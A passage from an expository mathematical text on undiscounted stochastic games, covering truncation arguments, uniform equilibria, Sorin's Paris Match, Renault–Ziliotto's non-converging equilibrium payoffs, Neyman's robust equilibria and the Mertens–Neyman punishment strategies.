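In the 150-stage version, both partners defect at stage 150 because nothing follows it. In the full game, defecting at that stage would mean giving up a valuable business, but the business will almost certainly have closed by then. The approximation works because mistakes at the cutoff matter only if play reaches it.

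The same method works for long-run averages if different endings lead to different absorbing payoffs. Once play ends, a player's long-run average is her final payoff. If final payoffs are at most R in absolute value and the truncated game assigns 0 to players who have not finished, truncation changes a payoff by at most R(1 − η)^K. An equilibrium of the truncated game is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the original game for ε = 2R(1 − η)^K.

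Such an equilibrium also works over all long horizons. The expected duration of play is at most n/η under every profile, so payoffs before the end have little effect on the average over T stages when T is much larger than n/η. The expected averages therefore converge to the expected final payoff at a rate that doesn't depend on the strategies.

### Why an exact stationary equilibrium exists

Truncation gives an approximate equilibrium whose strategies depend on the stage number, but when the end is certain, Sobel's method also gives an exact equilibrium in stationary strategies. The proof for discounted games uses β < 1 to make errors about the future shrink at each step. Without discounting, an error may not shrink in a single step, because the game may be certain to continue to the next stage. It does shrink when measured relative to the time left.

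Let w(z) be the longest expected time to the end that the players can jointly achieve from state z. In the three-bad-stages game, w is 14 after a good stage, 12 after one bad stage and 8 after two. Whatever the players do in state z, the expected value of w at the next stage is at most w(z) − 1, since one stage has passed.

Suppose two guesses about future payoffs differ by at most c · w(z′) in each state z′. After one step of the optimality equation, the results differ by at most c · (w(z) − 1) in state z. If w* is the largest value of w, this is at most

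(1 − 1/w*) · c · w(z).

The error relative to w is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − 1/w*, which is 13/14 in the example. Vrieze describes a condition of this type that Van der Wal used for zero-sum games. The condition also covers some games with countably many states.

Because of this contraction, the optimality equation has a single solution, which is continuous in the players' strategies. If a change in strategies alters the right-hand side by at most δ, the solution changes by at most δw*, compared with a bound of δ/(1 − β) in the discounted case. A player can't profit from payoffs that never arrive, because the probability that play is still going on tends to 0. The rest of the proof from Brouwer's theorem is unchanged and works for any number of players.

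The three-bad-stages game has several stationary equilibria. The table gives each partner's expected total under two of them, and the payoff to a partner who defects once while the other always cooperates.

| Bad stages in a row so far | Both always cooperate | She defects once, then both cooperate | Both always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 40 | 6 |
| 1 | 36 | 28 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 4 | 2 |

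A cooperator doesn't gain from a single defection, so permanent cooperation solves her optimality equation, and she doesn't gain from longer deviations either. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium because cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 2 and does not prevent a bad stage.

### Infinitely many states

The geometric bound depends on having finitely many states. Suppose chance draws a whole number k at the start, with probability 1/(k(k + 1)), and the game then lasts k stages. The game certainly ends, but it lasts more than t stages with probability 1/(t + 1), so its expected duration is infinite. A player who gets 1 at each stage therefore has an infinite expected total payoff.

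Cavazos-Cadena, Rodríguez-Gutiérrez and Sánchez-Guillermo (2021), in *Markov Stopping Games with an Absorbing State and Total Reward Criterion*, study a zero-sum game with countably many states. One player chooses actions and collects nonnegative payments from the other, who can stop the game at any stage by making a final payment. They assume that, if the second player never stops, play is certain to reach an absorbing state under every stationary strategy of the first. With compact action sets and continuous payoffs and transition probabilities, they prove that the same holds under history-dependent strategies. From any given state, the greatest probability of the game continuing past stage t tends to 0, though possibly more slowly from some states than from others. The map from guesses to values is not always a contraction, but they show that it has exactly one fixed point and that the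 game has an equilibrium. The second player's option to stop keeps the value finite even if the expected time to absorption is infinite.

For nonzero-sum games, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, prove that an equilibrium in Markov strategies exists under continuity conditions. No player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that depends on history. "Absorbing" here means that the game ends in finite expected time under every strategy profile. Discounted games are a special case. The theorem allows general state spaces, any finite number of players, and constraints on the players' expected payoffs.

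### Equilibria with prescribed payoffs

Every game that is certain to end has an equilibrium, but no algorithm can determine for every such game whether some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within a prescribed interval. This is true even for games that have only ten players and pay only at the end. Ummels and Wojtczak had proved this by translating computer programs into games, so that an algorithm for the games would also determine whether any given program halts. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the games in this translation always end.

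(Their "stopping games" are games that are certain to end. Simon and colleagues use the same term for games in which the players choose when to stop, and so may play forever.)

This result is compatible with the geometric bound. Truncation can show that some profile is very nearly an equilibrium with very nearly the required payoffs. But however small the allowed error is, the answer might change for a smaller one, so an exact equilibrium with those payoffs may still not exist.

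Henzinger and Thejaswini therefore also study an approximate version, in which the algorithm has to distinguish games where some exact equilibrium has payoffs in the required intervals from games where no ε-equilibrium does, even when each interval is extended by ε at both ends. The algorithm may give any answer for all other games.

They solve this problem in time exponential in the size of the game, though only polynomial in the number of digits needed to write ε. They first prove the geometric bound by treating all the players as a single agent who tries to prolong play. It follows that the players can replace any equilibrium after a fixed number of stages with stationary play, which changes payoffs and gains from deviating only slightly. If final payoffs are at most R in absolute value, the players can switch after Kn stages, where K is the smallest whole number for which

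(1 − pⁿ)^K ≤ ε/(8R).

With n = 3, p = 1/2, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this happens after 153 stages, and with n = 10, after more than 68,000.

Even with this limit, the players have infinitely many randomized strategies. For each profile, the algorithm keeps only two numbers per player, her expected payoff and the most she could get by deviating. These are enough to check whether the profile is an ε-equilibrium with the required payoffs. The algorithm divides the space of possible values into cubes small enough to keep the accumulated rounding error within the permitted amount, then works backward to find which cubes some profile can reach from each state.

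Henzinger and Thejaswini prove that the approximate problem is still PSPACE-hard, even if only one player moves at a time. If the players must use stationary strategies, even the exact problem can be solved in polynomial space. The exact problem is NP-complete under a different equilibrium concept, in which some players care only about the worst payoff that has positive probability and the others only about the best.

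### An end that the players can avoid

In the original partnership game, the ranking procedure fails at the first step because the only state to rank, "running", has no chance of ending under mutual cooperation. If both partners always cooperate, the business survives past every stage with probability 1, so truncating the game at any stage removes an important part of it.

Suppose the game must end by stage T. As calculated earlier, in the best equilibrium for both partners, they cooperate until the last stage and then defect, so each averages 3 − 1/T. If they follow the same strategies in the endless game, they certainly reach stage T, where their defections close the business with probability 0.6. Their long-run average depends on how they behave if the business stays open.

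| Cap | Average in the capped game | Long-run average if they cooperate after the cap | Long-run average if they defect after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| T = 1,000 | 2.999 | 1.2 | 0 |
| T = 1,000,000 | 2.999999 | 1.2 | 0 |

Moving the cap later does not reduce the error here, because the partners always reach the stage at which they would make a mistake, whereas in the three-bad-stages game they almost never do. The capped game therefore does not approximate the original game.

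Adding a small chance s that an outside event ends the game at each stage also changes the game, though it makes the end certain. Players who always cooperate then get an expected total of 3/s, but their long-run average falls from 3 to 0.

Sometimes an avoidable end causes no difficulty because avoiding it is too costly. Suppose a person can leave a queue by paying 5 once, or wait at a cost of 1 per stage. Waiting forever has infinite cost, and the equation for the lowest total cost,

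w = min(5, 1 + w),

has only the correct solution, w = 5. If waiting is free, the equation becomes w = min(5, w). Every number up to 5 then solves it, although the true cost is 0.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis develop the general theory for one player, allowing both positive and negative costs, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. The optimality equation has a unique solution if some stationary strategy is certain to reach the end and every stationary strategy that might not reach it has infinite cost from at least one state. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014) extends this approach to two-player zero-sum games, singling out strategies that leave the opponent with a one-player problem of this kind. The partnership game does not meet the condition because prolonging it gives each partner 3 per stage.

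If players aren't heavily penalized for endless play, even simple games may lack stationary equilibria. Hansen (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, considers games in which each player wins if play stays forever within a set of states assigned to her. Secchi and Sudderth had proved that these games always have an equilibrium, in which the players' behavior depends on the current state and on who has already lost. Hansen gives a two-player example that has stationary ε-equilibria but no stationary equilibrium, even though only one player moves at a time. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze showed that some two-player recursive games lack even stationary ε-equilibria.

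These failures also make stationary equilibria harder to look for. A stationary equilibrium always exists if the game is certain to end. Hansen and Sølvsten prove that for recursive games in general, deciding whether one exists is as hard as their question about payoffs in loop-free games.

### A bound on the time needed to return

Garcia and Smith (1998), in *Existence of Markov Perfect Equilibria (MPE) in Undiscounted Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games*, use finite games to study infinite-horizon ones. They bound the time needed to return to a given course of play. Their players have finitely many actions and use pure Markov strategies, transitions are deterministic, and payoffs are long-run averages.

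The condition is *uniformly bounded reachability*. For any possible endless sequence of states, the players must be able to act together to bring play from any state off the sequence back onto it within L stages, where the same L works in every case. The partnership game violates this condition because a dissolved business can't reopen.

To avoid shortsighted behavior near the last stage, Garcia and Smith require play in each finite game to reach a target state at stage T. A player may deviate only in ways that still reach the target. They assume that targets exist for which these games have equilibria, and they take a limit of such equilibria as T grows.

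They then argue that the limit is an equilibrium of the endless game. Suppose a player deviates for N stages and play returns to its original course within L more stages. If stage payoffs are at most M in absolute value, the return can lower her total payoff by at most 2ML, or 2ML/N per stage of the deviation, which becomes negligible as N grows. Any deviation that raised her long-run average would therefore also be profitable in a long enough finite game.

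The argument has a gap, because bounded reachability means only that the players could return within L stages, and their equilibrium strategies may not bring them back until just before stage T. A game with two states, "home" and "away", shows the problem. Player 1 can leave home on his own, but both players must agree to return. He gets 0 per stage at home and either 1 or −1 per stage away, as Player 2 chooses. Player 2 always gets 0. Returning takes one stage, so the reachability condition holds with L = 1.

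Let home be the target at stage T. If Player 1 leaves, Player 2 plans to give him 1 per stage up to about stage √T and −1 per stage after that, until both return just in time for stage T. When T is large, he would lose more than he gained by leaving, so he stays at home. Player 2 has no reason to change her plan because she always gets 0. These strategies are an equilibrium of the finite game with this target.

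As T grows, Player 2 would start punishing Player 1 later and later. In the limit she never punishes him, so the limit is not an equilibrium, because he can raise his long-run average from 0 to 1 by leaving home permanently. The infinite-horizon game does have an equilibrium, in which Player 2 would always give him −1 if he left, so the example refutes the limiting argument but not the existence theorem. The argument works if the equilibrium strategies themselves bring play back to its original course within L stages.

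Garcia and Smith's main application is a market in which two firms take turns setting prices, each of which lasts for two periods. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and the firms share it if their prices are equal. The reachability condition holds because a firm can return to an earlier price at its next turn. This does not imply that the firms' equilibrium strategies end every price war that quickly.

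## Can the infinite game be solved as the limit of longer and longer finite games?

Garcia and Smith's argument failed because Player 2's punishment began later and later in the finite games and vanished in the limit. Taking a limit is still the natural way to try to solve the infinite game, because every T-stage game and every discounted game has an equilibrium, and one can follow these equilibria as T grows or as β approaches 1. The strategies always have a limit along some sequence of horizons or discount factors, but that limit may not be an equilibrium of the undiscounted game. In some games, even the payoffs stay bounded away from every equilibrium payoff of the infinite game.

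### What converges

We choose one equilibrium of the T-stage game for each T. It gives the probability of every action after every history of fewer than T stages. The infinite game has infinitely many histories, but they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probabilities after history 1 form a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, so they converge along some increasing sequence of horizons. That sequence has a subsequence along which the probabilities after history 2 also converge, and so on for each later history. Taking the first horizon from the first sequence, the second from the second, and so on gives a single sequence along which the probabilities converge after every history. Their limits define a profile σ* for the infinite game. For stationary equilibria of discounted games, one step is enough, because a stationary profile is a single finite list of probabilities.

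For any fixed N, the T-stage equilibria in this sequence are almost identical to σ* over the first N stages once T is large. But those stages make up only N/T of the T-stage average, so the payoffs can be very different.

Suppose the partners in the original partnership game cooperate for the first √T stages and then defect. This is an equilibrium of the T-stage game, because a surviving business is always worth at least 2 to each partner, and cooperation requires a value of only 5/3. Each partner averages 0.33 for T = 100, 0.03 for T = 10,000 and 0.003 for T = 1,000,000. As T grows, these averages approach 0, but the strategies approach permanent cooperation, which happens to be an equilibrium of the endless game and gives each partner an average of 3.

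The limit may also fail to be an equilibrium, as in the Big Match, where Player 1 never stops in the limit.

### Continuity at infinity

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used a condition that rules out such jumps. A game is *continuous at infinity* if, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that any two plays that agree for the first N stages give each player payoffs that differ by at most ε. He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine's 1983 paper with proving that infinite-horizon games with finitely many actions have subgame-perfect equilibria under this condition.

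The limit argument then works as follows. Let ω(N) be the largest difference in payoffs between plays that agree for N stages, so that ω(N) tends to 0. Cut the game off by fixing all actions after stage T, and let σᵀ be an equilibrium of the resulting finite game. Actions after stage T change a payoff by at most ω(T), so in the full game

γᵢ(τ, σᵀ₋ᵢ) ≤ γᵢ(σᵀ) + 2ω(T)

for every player i and every strategy τ. Now let T grow along the convergent sequence. The probabilities of what happens in the first N stages converge, and later events matter by at most ω(N), which is as small as desired for large N. Both payoffs therefore converge to the payoffs under σ*, and the error term disappears:

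γᵢ(τ, σ*₋ᵢ) ≤ γᵢ(σ*).

So σ* is an equilibrium.

Discounted payoffs meet the condition. If stage payoffs lie between 0 and 4, as in the partnership game, two plays that agree for the first N stages have normalized discounted payoffs that differ by at most 4β^N.

| Payoff rule | Stages after which the rest of play matters by at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| β = 0.9 | 57 |
| β = 0.99 | 597 |
| β = 0.999 | 5,989 |
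| Long-run average | No number is enough |

Long-run average payoffs do not meet this condition. Suppose two pairs of players each cooperate for a million stages, after which one pair keeps cooperating forever and the other defects forever. Their long-run averages are 3 and 0, however long both pairs cooperated at first.

*Continuous Positional Payoffs* notes that mean payoffs are *prefix-independent*, meaning that removing any finite beginning from a stream leaves its payoff unchanged. A prefix-independent rule can be continuous only if it assigns the same payoff to every stream. If we follow one stream for N stages and then switch to another, the payoff equals that of the second stream by prefix independence. By continuity, this payoff also approaches that of the first stream as N grows, so the two streams must have equal payoffs.

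Continuity at infinity is sufficient for the limit argument but not necessary. In the three-bad-stages game, a lucky business can last for any number of stages and collect any total, so total payoffs are not continuous at infinity. But very long plays are so unlikely that expected payoffs are still continuous in the players' strategies, and the same proof works.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

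Suppose the partnership continues whatever the partners do. Each still gets 3 per stage if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and her partner gets 0. This is an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, with only one state.

If the last stage is known, the partners defect at every stage in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that someone cooperates with positive probability, and consider the last stage at which this happens. The partners will defect afterward, so the cooperator can expect only 2 at each later stage. If she defects from that stage on, she gains at least 1 immediately and still gets at least 2 at each later stage, so she would rather deviate. The argument doesn't require threats to be credible, so allowing equilibria that are not subgame-perfect adds no cooperation.

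In the infinite game, both partners can cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. If both keep cooperating, each averages 3, while a partner who deviates averages at most 2 in the long run. As in the original game, no deviation raises the deviator's average over T stages by more than 1/T, so (3, 3) is a uniform equilibrium payoff.

The *folk theorem* for repeated games states that the equilibrium payoffs of the infinite game are all the payoffs that the players can jointly achieve and that give each player at least her minmax value, which is 2 here. These payoffs fill the quadrilateral with corners (2, 2), (2, 10/3), (3, 3) and (10/3, 2). The finite games have only the equilibrium payoff (2, 2), however long they last.

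Letting β approach 1 works better in this game, because a discounted game has no last stage at which cooperation could start to unravel. The same threat sustains cooperation in the discounted game if 3 ≥ 4(1 − β) + 2β, that is, if β ≥ 1/2.

One can also recover the missing cooperation from finite games by allowing small errors. With β = 0.9 and a cutoff after 50 stages, a partner gains only about 0.0006 in normalized payoff by defecting at the last stage. In general, if a game is continuous at infinity, each of its equilibria is a 2ω(T)-equilibrium of the game cut off at T. Its equilibria are therefore exactly the limits of finite-horizon ε-equilibria with ε tending to 0 as T grows. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) extends this approach beyond finite horizons, giving a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria of a game to be limits of ε-equilibria of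 games with smaller strategy spaces.

### Sorin's game

For zero-sum games, Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the values of the T-stage and discounted games converge to a common limit. This limit is also the value of the infinite game, even when the strategies do not carry over in the limit. For nonzero-sum games, Mertens showed that the discounted equilibrium payoffs have at least one limit point as β approaches 1. If every such point were an equilibrium payoff of the infinite game, it would follow that the infinite game has an equilibrium payoff.

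Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, refuted this conjecture with a two-player absorbing game known as the Paris Match. Each entry in its payoff matrix lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Top** | 1, 0 forever | 0, 2 forever |
| **Player 1 chooses Bottom** | 0, 1 for one stage; they play on | 1, 0 for one stage; they play on |

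Player 1's payoffs are those of the Big Match, and his minmax value is 1/2. Player 2's minmax value is 2/3, which she can secure by choosing Left with probability 2/3 at every stage. Sorin calls the pair (1/2, 2/3) the *threat point*.

| Version of the game | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|
| T stages, for any T | Only (1/2, 2/3) |
| Discounted, for any β below 1 | Only (1/2, 2/3) |
| Endless, uniform equilibrium payoffs | All (a, 2 − 2a) with a between 1/2 and 2/3 |

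The infinite game's equilibrium payoffs form a segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), which does not contain the threat point. Both players do better than at the threat point everywhere on the segment except at its ends, where one does better and the other does equally well. At (0.6, 0.8), for example, Player 1 gains 0.1 and Player 2 gains about 0.13.

In the finite game, suppose that k stages are left, Player 1 chooses Top with probability s, and each later stage is worth 2/3 to Player 2 if play continues. Left gives her an expected total of (1 − s)(1 + 2(k − 1)/3), and Right gives her 2ks + (1 − s) · 2(k − 1)/3. These are equal when 1 − s = 2ks, so s = 1/(2k + 1), and either choice then gives her 2k/3. A similar calculation shows that she chooses Left with probability 1/2, which gives Player 1 an average of 1/2 per stage.

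Sorin proves that in every equilibrium, both players must randomize at every stage until Top occurs. After Bottom, the rest of play must therefore be an equilibrium of the shorter game, and by induction its payoff is the threat point. The players therefore cannot use later play to reward or punish each other.

*The discounted game.* Without a last stage, Sorin considers the highest equilibrium payoff u that Player 1 can get. Let t be the probability of Left at the first stage of that equilibrium. Player 1 randomizes, so both of his actions give him u. Top gives him t, so u = t. Bottom gives him 1 − t now and at most u later, so

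u ≤ (1 − β)(1 − t) + βu,

which simplifies to u ≤ 1 − t = 1 − u. His payoff is therefore at most 1/2, which is also the least he can accept. A similar argument holds Player 2 to 2/3.

In equilibrium, at each stage, Player 1 chooses Top with probability (1 − β)/(3 − β) and Player 2 chooses Left with probability 1/2. Player 1's probability is 1/21 for β = 0.9, 1/201 for β = 0.99 and 1/2,001 for β = 0.999. In the limit as β approaches 1, Player 1 never chooses Top, so both players average 1/2. These limit strategies are not an equilibrium, because Player 2 could get 1 by choosing Left forever.

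The limit profile also gives Player 2 less than the 2/3 she gets in every discounted game. In the discounted games, she gets 1/2 per stage on average before Top occurs and an expected 1 per stage afterward. As β approaches 1, Top occurs later and later, but the stages from Top onward always carry exactly one third of the discounted weight, so her payoff is (2/3) · (1/2) + (1/3) · 1 = 2/3. Under the limit profile, Top never occurs, so she gets only 1/2 on average.

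In the infinite game, payoffs are long-run averages, so the stages before Top affect them only if Top never occurs. If Player 1 chooses Bottom forever, the players' average payoffs add up to 1, but their minmax values add up to 7/6. At least one player would get less than they could secure, and would deviate. So in any uniform equilibrium, Top must occur with probability close to 1. The payoffs must therefore lie close to the line between (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the threat point lies well below that line.

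To support the payoff (a, 2 − 2a), Player 2 chooses Left with probability a at every stage. Player 1 uses a strategy like the counter in the Big Match, which makes Top more likely when Player 2 has chosen Left too often. Top gives Player 1 a, while Bottom forever would give him 1 − a, which is no better because a is at least 1/2. If Player 2 deviates and Top still occurs, Player 1's strategy limits her expected payoff to about 2 − 2a. Top can fail to occur only if she keeps the frequency of Left at or below about a. She then gets at most about a, which is no more than 2 − 2a because a is at most 2/3.

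Sorin points out that a stricter equilibrium concept cannot close the gap, since the finite and discounted games have only one equilibrium payoff. Allowing approximate equilibria closes part of it, because any uniform equilibrium payoff is by definition close to the payoff of some ε-equilibrium in every long finite game. But collecting the ε-equilibrium payoffs of each long game separately would also include the threat point, which is not a uniform equilibrium payoff. A different strategy profile supports the threat point at each horizon, whereas a uniform equilibrium payoff requires the same profile to work for all long horizons.

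*The Modified Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2018) describes existence proofs that use limits of discounted equilibria to construct uniform ε-equilibria, sometimes after capping the players' payoffs.

### Equilibrium payoffs that never settle

In Sorin's game, the set of discounted equilibrium payoffs stays the same as β approaches 1. But Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, give the first examples of games in which the corresponding set has no limit.

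They first prove that the set of payoffs from stationary equilibria always converges as β approaches 1. These equilibria are the solutions to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities in β and the players' probabilities, and such solutions cannot oscillate forever. One can therefore choose an equilibrium payoff for each β so that the chosen payoffs converge.

History-dependent equilibria need not behave so well. Versions of the folk theorem exist for stochastic games, including one by Prajit Dutta from 1995, but Renault and Ziliotto note that they require the game not to depend too much on its initial state. This excludes games with several absorbing states that have different equilibrium payoffs, as in their own example:

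1. Player 1 either ends the game, which gives (1/2, 0) forever, or passes.
2. If he passes, Player 2 either ends the game, which gives (0, 1/2) from the next stage onward, or passes.
3. If both have passed, each player chooses Stay or Switch at every stage. If both choose Stay, they get (1, 0) and choose again. If both choose Switch, they get (0, 1) forever. If their choices differ, they get (−1, −1) forever.

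Passing gives both players 1/2 for that stage. Player 1 will pass only if he expects at least 1/2 from the last part of the game, and Player 2 has the same requirement. Their payoffs there never add up to more than 1, so each must get exactly 1/2. The only way to achieve this is to choose Stay for N stages and then Switch, where the first N stages carry exactly half the discounted weight:

β^N = 1/2.

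For N = 10 this requires β to be about 0.9330, and for N = 100, about 0.9931. At these discount factors, Player 1 is indifferent between passing and ending the game. By randomizing, he can give Player 2 any payoff from 0 to 1/2, so the equilibrium payoffs form the segment from (1/2, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). At every other discount factor, Player 1 ends the game immediately, and (1/2, 0) is the only equilibrium payoff. Both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1, so the set of equilibrium payoffs keeps switching between the segment and the point as β approaches 1. In the T-stage games, the set is the segment when T is even and the point when T is odd.

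The only uniform equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 0). Renault and Ziliotto consider it the reasonable prediction for very patient players, because it is also the limit of every convergent choice of discounted equilibrium payoffs. If the players could toss a public coin at the start of the last part, each could get an expected payoff of 1/2 at every discount factor.

This example depends on payoffs that balance exactly, but Renault and Ziliotto construct another that still works when the payoffs change slightly. Player 1 can accept (1, 1) forever or lead both players into a state where each gets −1 per stage until they end the game, possibly with (3, −2) forever. He will randomize only if M stages at −1 followed by 3 forever are worth exactly 1 to him, which again requires β^M = 1/2. Player 2 can get any payoff from −1 to 1 in equilibrium at such discount factors, but nothing strictly between −1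 and 1 at any others. Small changes in the payoffs may move these discount factors, but infinitely many of them remain close to 1.

The situation is worse if the players cannot see the state and receive only public signals about it. Renault and Ziliotto construct a symmetric two-player game of this kind with 13 states, four actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The players always know their current payoff functions. For one choice of parameters, both players' equilibrium payoffs lie between 0.25 and 0.35 at some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, and between 0.65 and 0.75 at others. So no choice of equilibrium payoffs converges as the discount factor tends to 1, and the game has no uniform equilibrium payoff. Convergence still fails if the payoffs change slightly, and also if a mediator sends the players private messages during play.

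### One profile for many time preferences

The discounted equilibria of Sorin's game require the players to know the discount factor β quite precisely. Suppose they use the equilibrium for β = 0.99, in which Player 1 chooses Top with probability 1/201, but the true value is 0.999. Player 2 then gets about 0.92, but she could get about 1.67 by always choosing Right.

Neyman asks when players can avoid this sensitivity. His theorems cover all *impatient valuations*, which are weighted averages of stage payoffs in which the weights never increase from one stage to the next:

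w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ … ≥ 0 and total weight 1.

T-stage averages and discounted payoffs are special cases of valuations, and different players may have different valuations. The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights at any one stage.

All very patient valuations are close together by this measure. A 1,000-stage average gives each stage a weight of at most 0.001, and a million-stage average gives even less, so the distance between them is below 0.001. Yet the two averages can be very different for the same stream. If the payoff is 1 for the first 1,000 stages and 0 after that, the first average is 1 and the second is 0.001.

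A profile σ is a *robust ε-equilibrium* for a set U of valuation profiles (one valuation per player) if

(player i's payoff from any deviation, under u) ≤ (her payoff from σ, under w) + ε

for every player i and all u and w in U. No player can then gain more than ε by deviating under any valuation in the set, and her payoff from σ also varies by at most ε across the set. A game *has robust equilibria* if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every set of valuation profiles with diameter below δ has a robust ε-equilibrium.

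Neyman proves that a finite stochastic game has robust equilibria if and only if it has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Robust equilibria imply a uniform equilibrium payoff because, for any δ, all sufficiently long T-stage averages belong to one set of patient valuations with diameter below δ. A profile that is robust for this set is an approximate equilibrium at all those horizons, and its payoffs are nearly the same across them, as a uniform equilibrium payoff requires.

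The converse must also cover players who care about both the present and the distant future. A player might give half the weight to the first stage and spread the rest evenly over the next T stages. As T grows, the weight on each later stage tends to 0, but together those stages still carry half the total. Players with such preferences can treat the uniform equilibrium payoffs as the value of the distant future, solve the early stages backward from there, and then switch to a profile that supports those payoffs. Neyman proves that adding limits of this kind makes the space of valuations compact, so for any ε, finitely many strategy profiles cover all time preferences, with each profile robust in its own region.

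Only approximate equilibria can be robust. In one of Neyman's examples, a single player chooses whether to get 1 in the first stage and 0 forever after, or 0 in the first stage and 1 forever after. Her optimal choice switches when the weight on the first stage passes 1/2, but near that point both choices are almost optimal.

Robust strategies may also have to depend on history, as in the Big Match, even though each fixed valuation in a finite zero-sum game has optimal Markov strategies. Neyman combines his results with Sobel's theorem to show that Markov strategies are enough in irreducible games.

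The theorem does not prove that every finite game has robust equilibria. For three or more players, that question is equivalent to the open question about uniform equilibrium payoffs. If a finite game had no uniform equilibrium payoff, then for some ε > 0, even arbitrarily small uncertainty about time preferences could rule out a robust ε-equilibrium.

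## How was existence proved for two players?

The proof for two players relies on threatening to hold a deviator to the minmax value. In an endless game without discounting, the punishment must work over every long horizon. Mertens and Neyman showed in 1981 that such punishments exist. Vrieze and Thuijsman used them in 1989 to find equilibria of two-player absorbing games, and Vieille extended the result to all finite two-player games in 2000.

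### Discounted values as the players become patient

Mertens and Neyman built on a result about zero-sum games that Bewley and Kohlberg had published in 1976. For a given discount rate λ = 1 − β, a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities describes the players' optimal stationary strategies and the value v_λ(z) of each state z. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg makes it possible to eliminate the strategies, which leaves polynomial conditions on λ and the values alone. It follows that, for λ close to 0, each value is a power series in λ^(1/k) for some whole number k:

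v_λ(z) = c₀ + c₁λ^(1/k) + c₂λ^(2/k) + …

Renault works out an example that is Everett's coin game in matrix form. If a win counts as 1 at every stage from then on, Player 2's value solves

(1 − λ)v² − 2v + 1 = 0,

which gives v_λ = 1/(1 + √λ) = 1 − √λ + λ − …, so here k = 2. The value is about 0.91 for λ = 0.01 and 0.99 for λ = 0.0001. Player 2's optimal probability of guessing heads is 1 − v_λ, which also shrinks like √λ.

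The series implies that v_λ converges as λ goes to 0. It also implies that the rate of change of v_λ is at most a constant times λ^(1/k − 1), so the total change between 0 and any small λ is finite.

### A discount rate that responds to payoffs

If Player 1 knew the discount rate, he could play the optimal stationary strategy for it. The undiscounted game has no discount rate, and in the Big Match no fixed choice of rate is good enough. Mertens and Neyman let Player 1 choose a new discount rate as play goes on, depending on how well he has done so far.

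In the version that Vieille (2000), in *Two-player stochastic games I*, uses, Player 1 keeps a counter α, which starts at or above a large number m. After a stage in state z with payoff g, he updates it to

max(m, α + g − v(z) + ε/2),

where v(z) is the limit of v_λ(z). At the next stage he plays an optimal strategy of the discounted game with rate

λ = 1/(α ln² α).

High payoffs raise the counter and make the player more patient, while low payoffs make him less patient, so he takes more risks to improve his position. In the Big Match, the counter works like Blackwell and Ferguson's. Player 2 can use the same method in Everett's game, where she gets 0 at every stage before the game ends, so her counter stays at m and she guesses heads with the same small probability every time.

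The proof has four parts.

1. *Position and payoff.* Since Player 1 plays optimally for the rate λ, the expected value of λg + (1 − λ)v_λ(z′) is at least v_λ(z), where z′ is the next state. The value of his position can therefore fall, in expectation, by at most λ times the amount by which today's payoff exceeds the value of the next state.
2. *The total loss.* The counter adds up these excess payoffs, and λ falls as the counter grows. Even if the counter rises from m to infinity, the total loss is only about the integral of 1/(α ln² α) from m onward, which is 1/ln m. When the counter falls, his position improves at the same rate.
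3. *The changing discount rate.* Each update also changes v_λ slightly. Bewley and Kohlberg's bound makes this change small compared with ελ when m is large, and the extra ε/2 in the counter covers it.
4. *The average payoff.* His position therefore stays nearly as good as at the start. The counter cannot fall below m, so his payoffs add up to almost the value of his position at each stage. The exception is when the lower limit m has to hold the counter up, but Renault's version of the proof shows that the expected number of such stages is finite.

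If stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, keeping 1/ln m below 0.1 requires m to be above 22,000. So the strategy can take a very long time to become effective, but that time does not depend on what the opponent does.

Mertens and Neyman conclude that, for every ε > 0, each player has a strategy that guarantees the value to within ε in the infinite game and in every finite game longer than some N stages. The same N works against every strategy of the opponent. They note that Monash had independently announced a weaker theorem, in which N could depend on the opponent's strategy.

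### From values to threats

The theorem applies to a nonzero-sum game if we replace Player 2's payoffs with the negative of Player 1's, so that her only aim is to hurt him. The resulting zero-sum game has a value v₁(z) in each state z, which is Player 1's minmax value in the original game. For any ε > 0, Player 2 has a punishment strategy that keeps his average payoff below v₁(z) + ε over all sufficiently long horizons. Player 1 can punish her in the same way.

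A deviation may itself change the state before the punishment begins. If Player 1 takes an action a that he should never take, and Player 2 is using the mixed action y, he can expect about

E[v₁(next state) | z, a, y]

in the long run. The agreed course of play has to give him at least this much for every such a.

Some deviations are harder to detect. If Player 1 is supposed to toss a fair coin to choose his action, no single action proves that he didn't. Player 2 therefore has to track his choices over time and punish him if their frequencies stray too far from the agreed probabilities. The test must almost never punish an honest player, however long the game lasts, and it must catch a cheat before he profits from cheating.

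### Absorbing games

Vrieze and Thuijsman's proof starts from the discounted games, which are known to have stationary equilibria. Let rᵢ(a, b) be player i's stage payoff while play continues, p(a, b) the probability that the actions a and b end play, and uᵢ(a, b) player i's expected payoff if they do.

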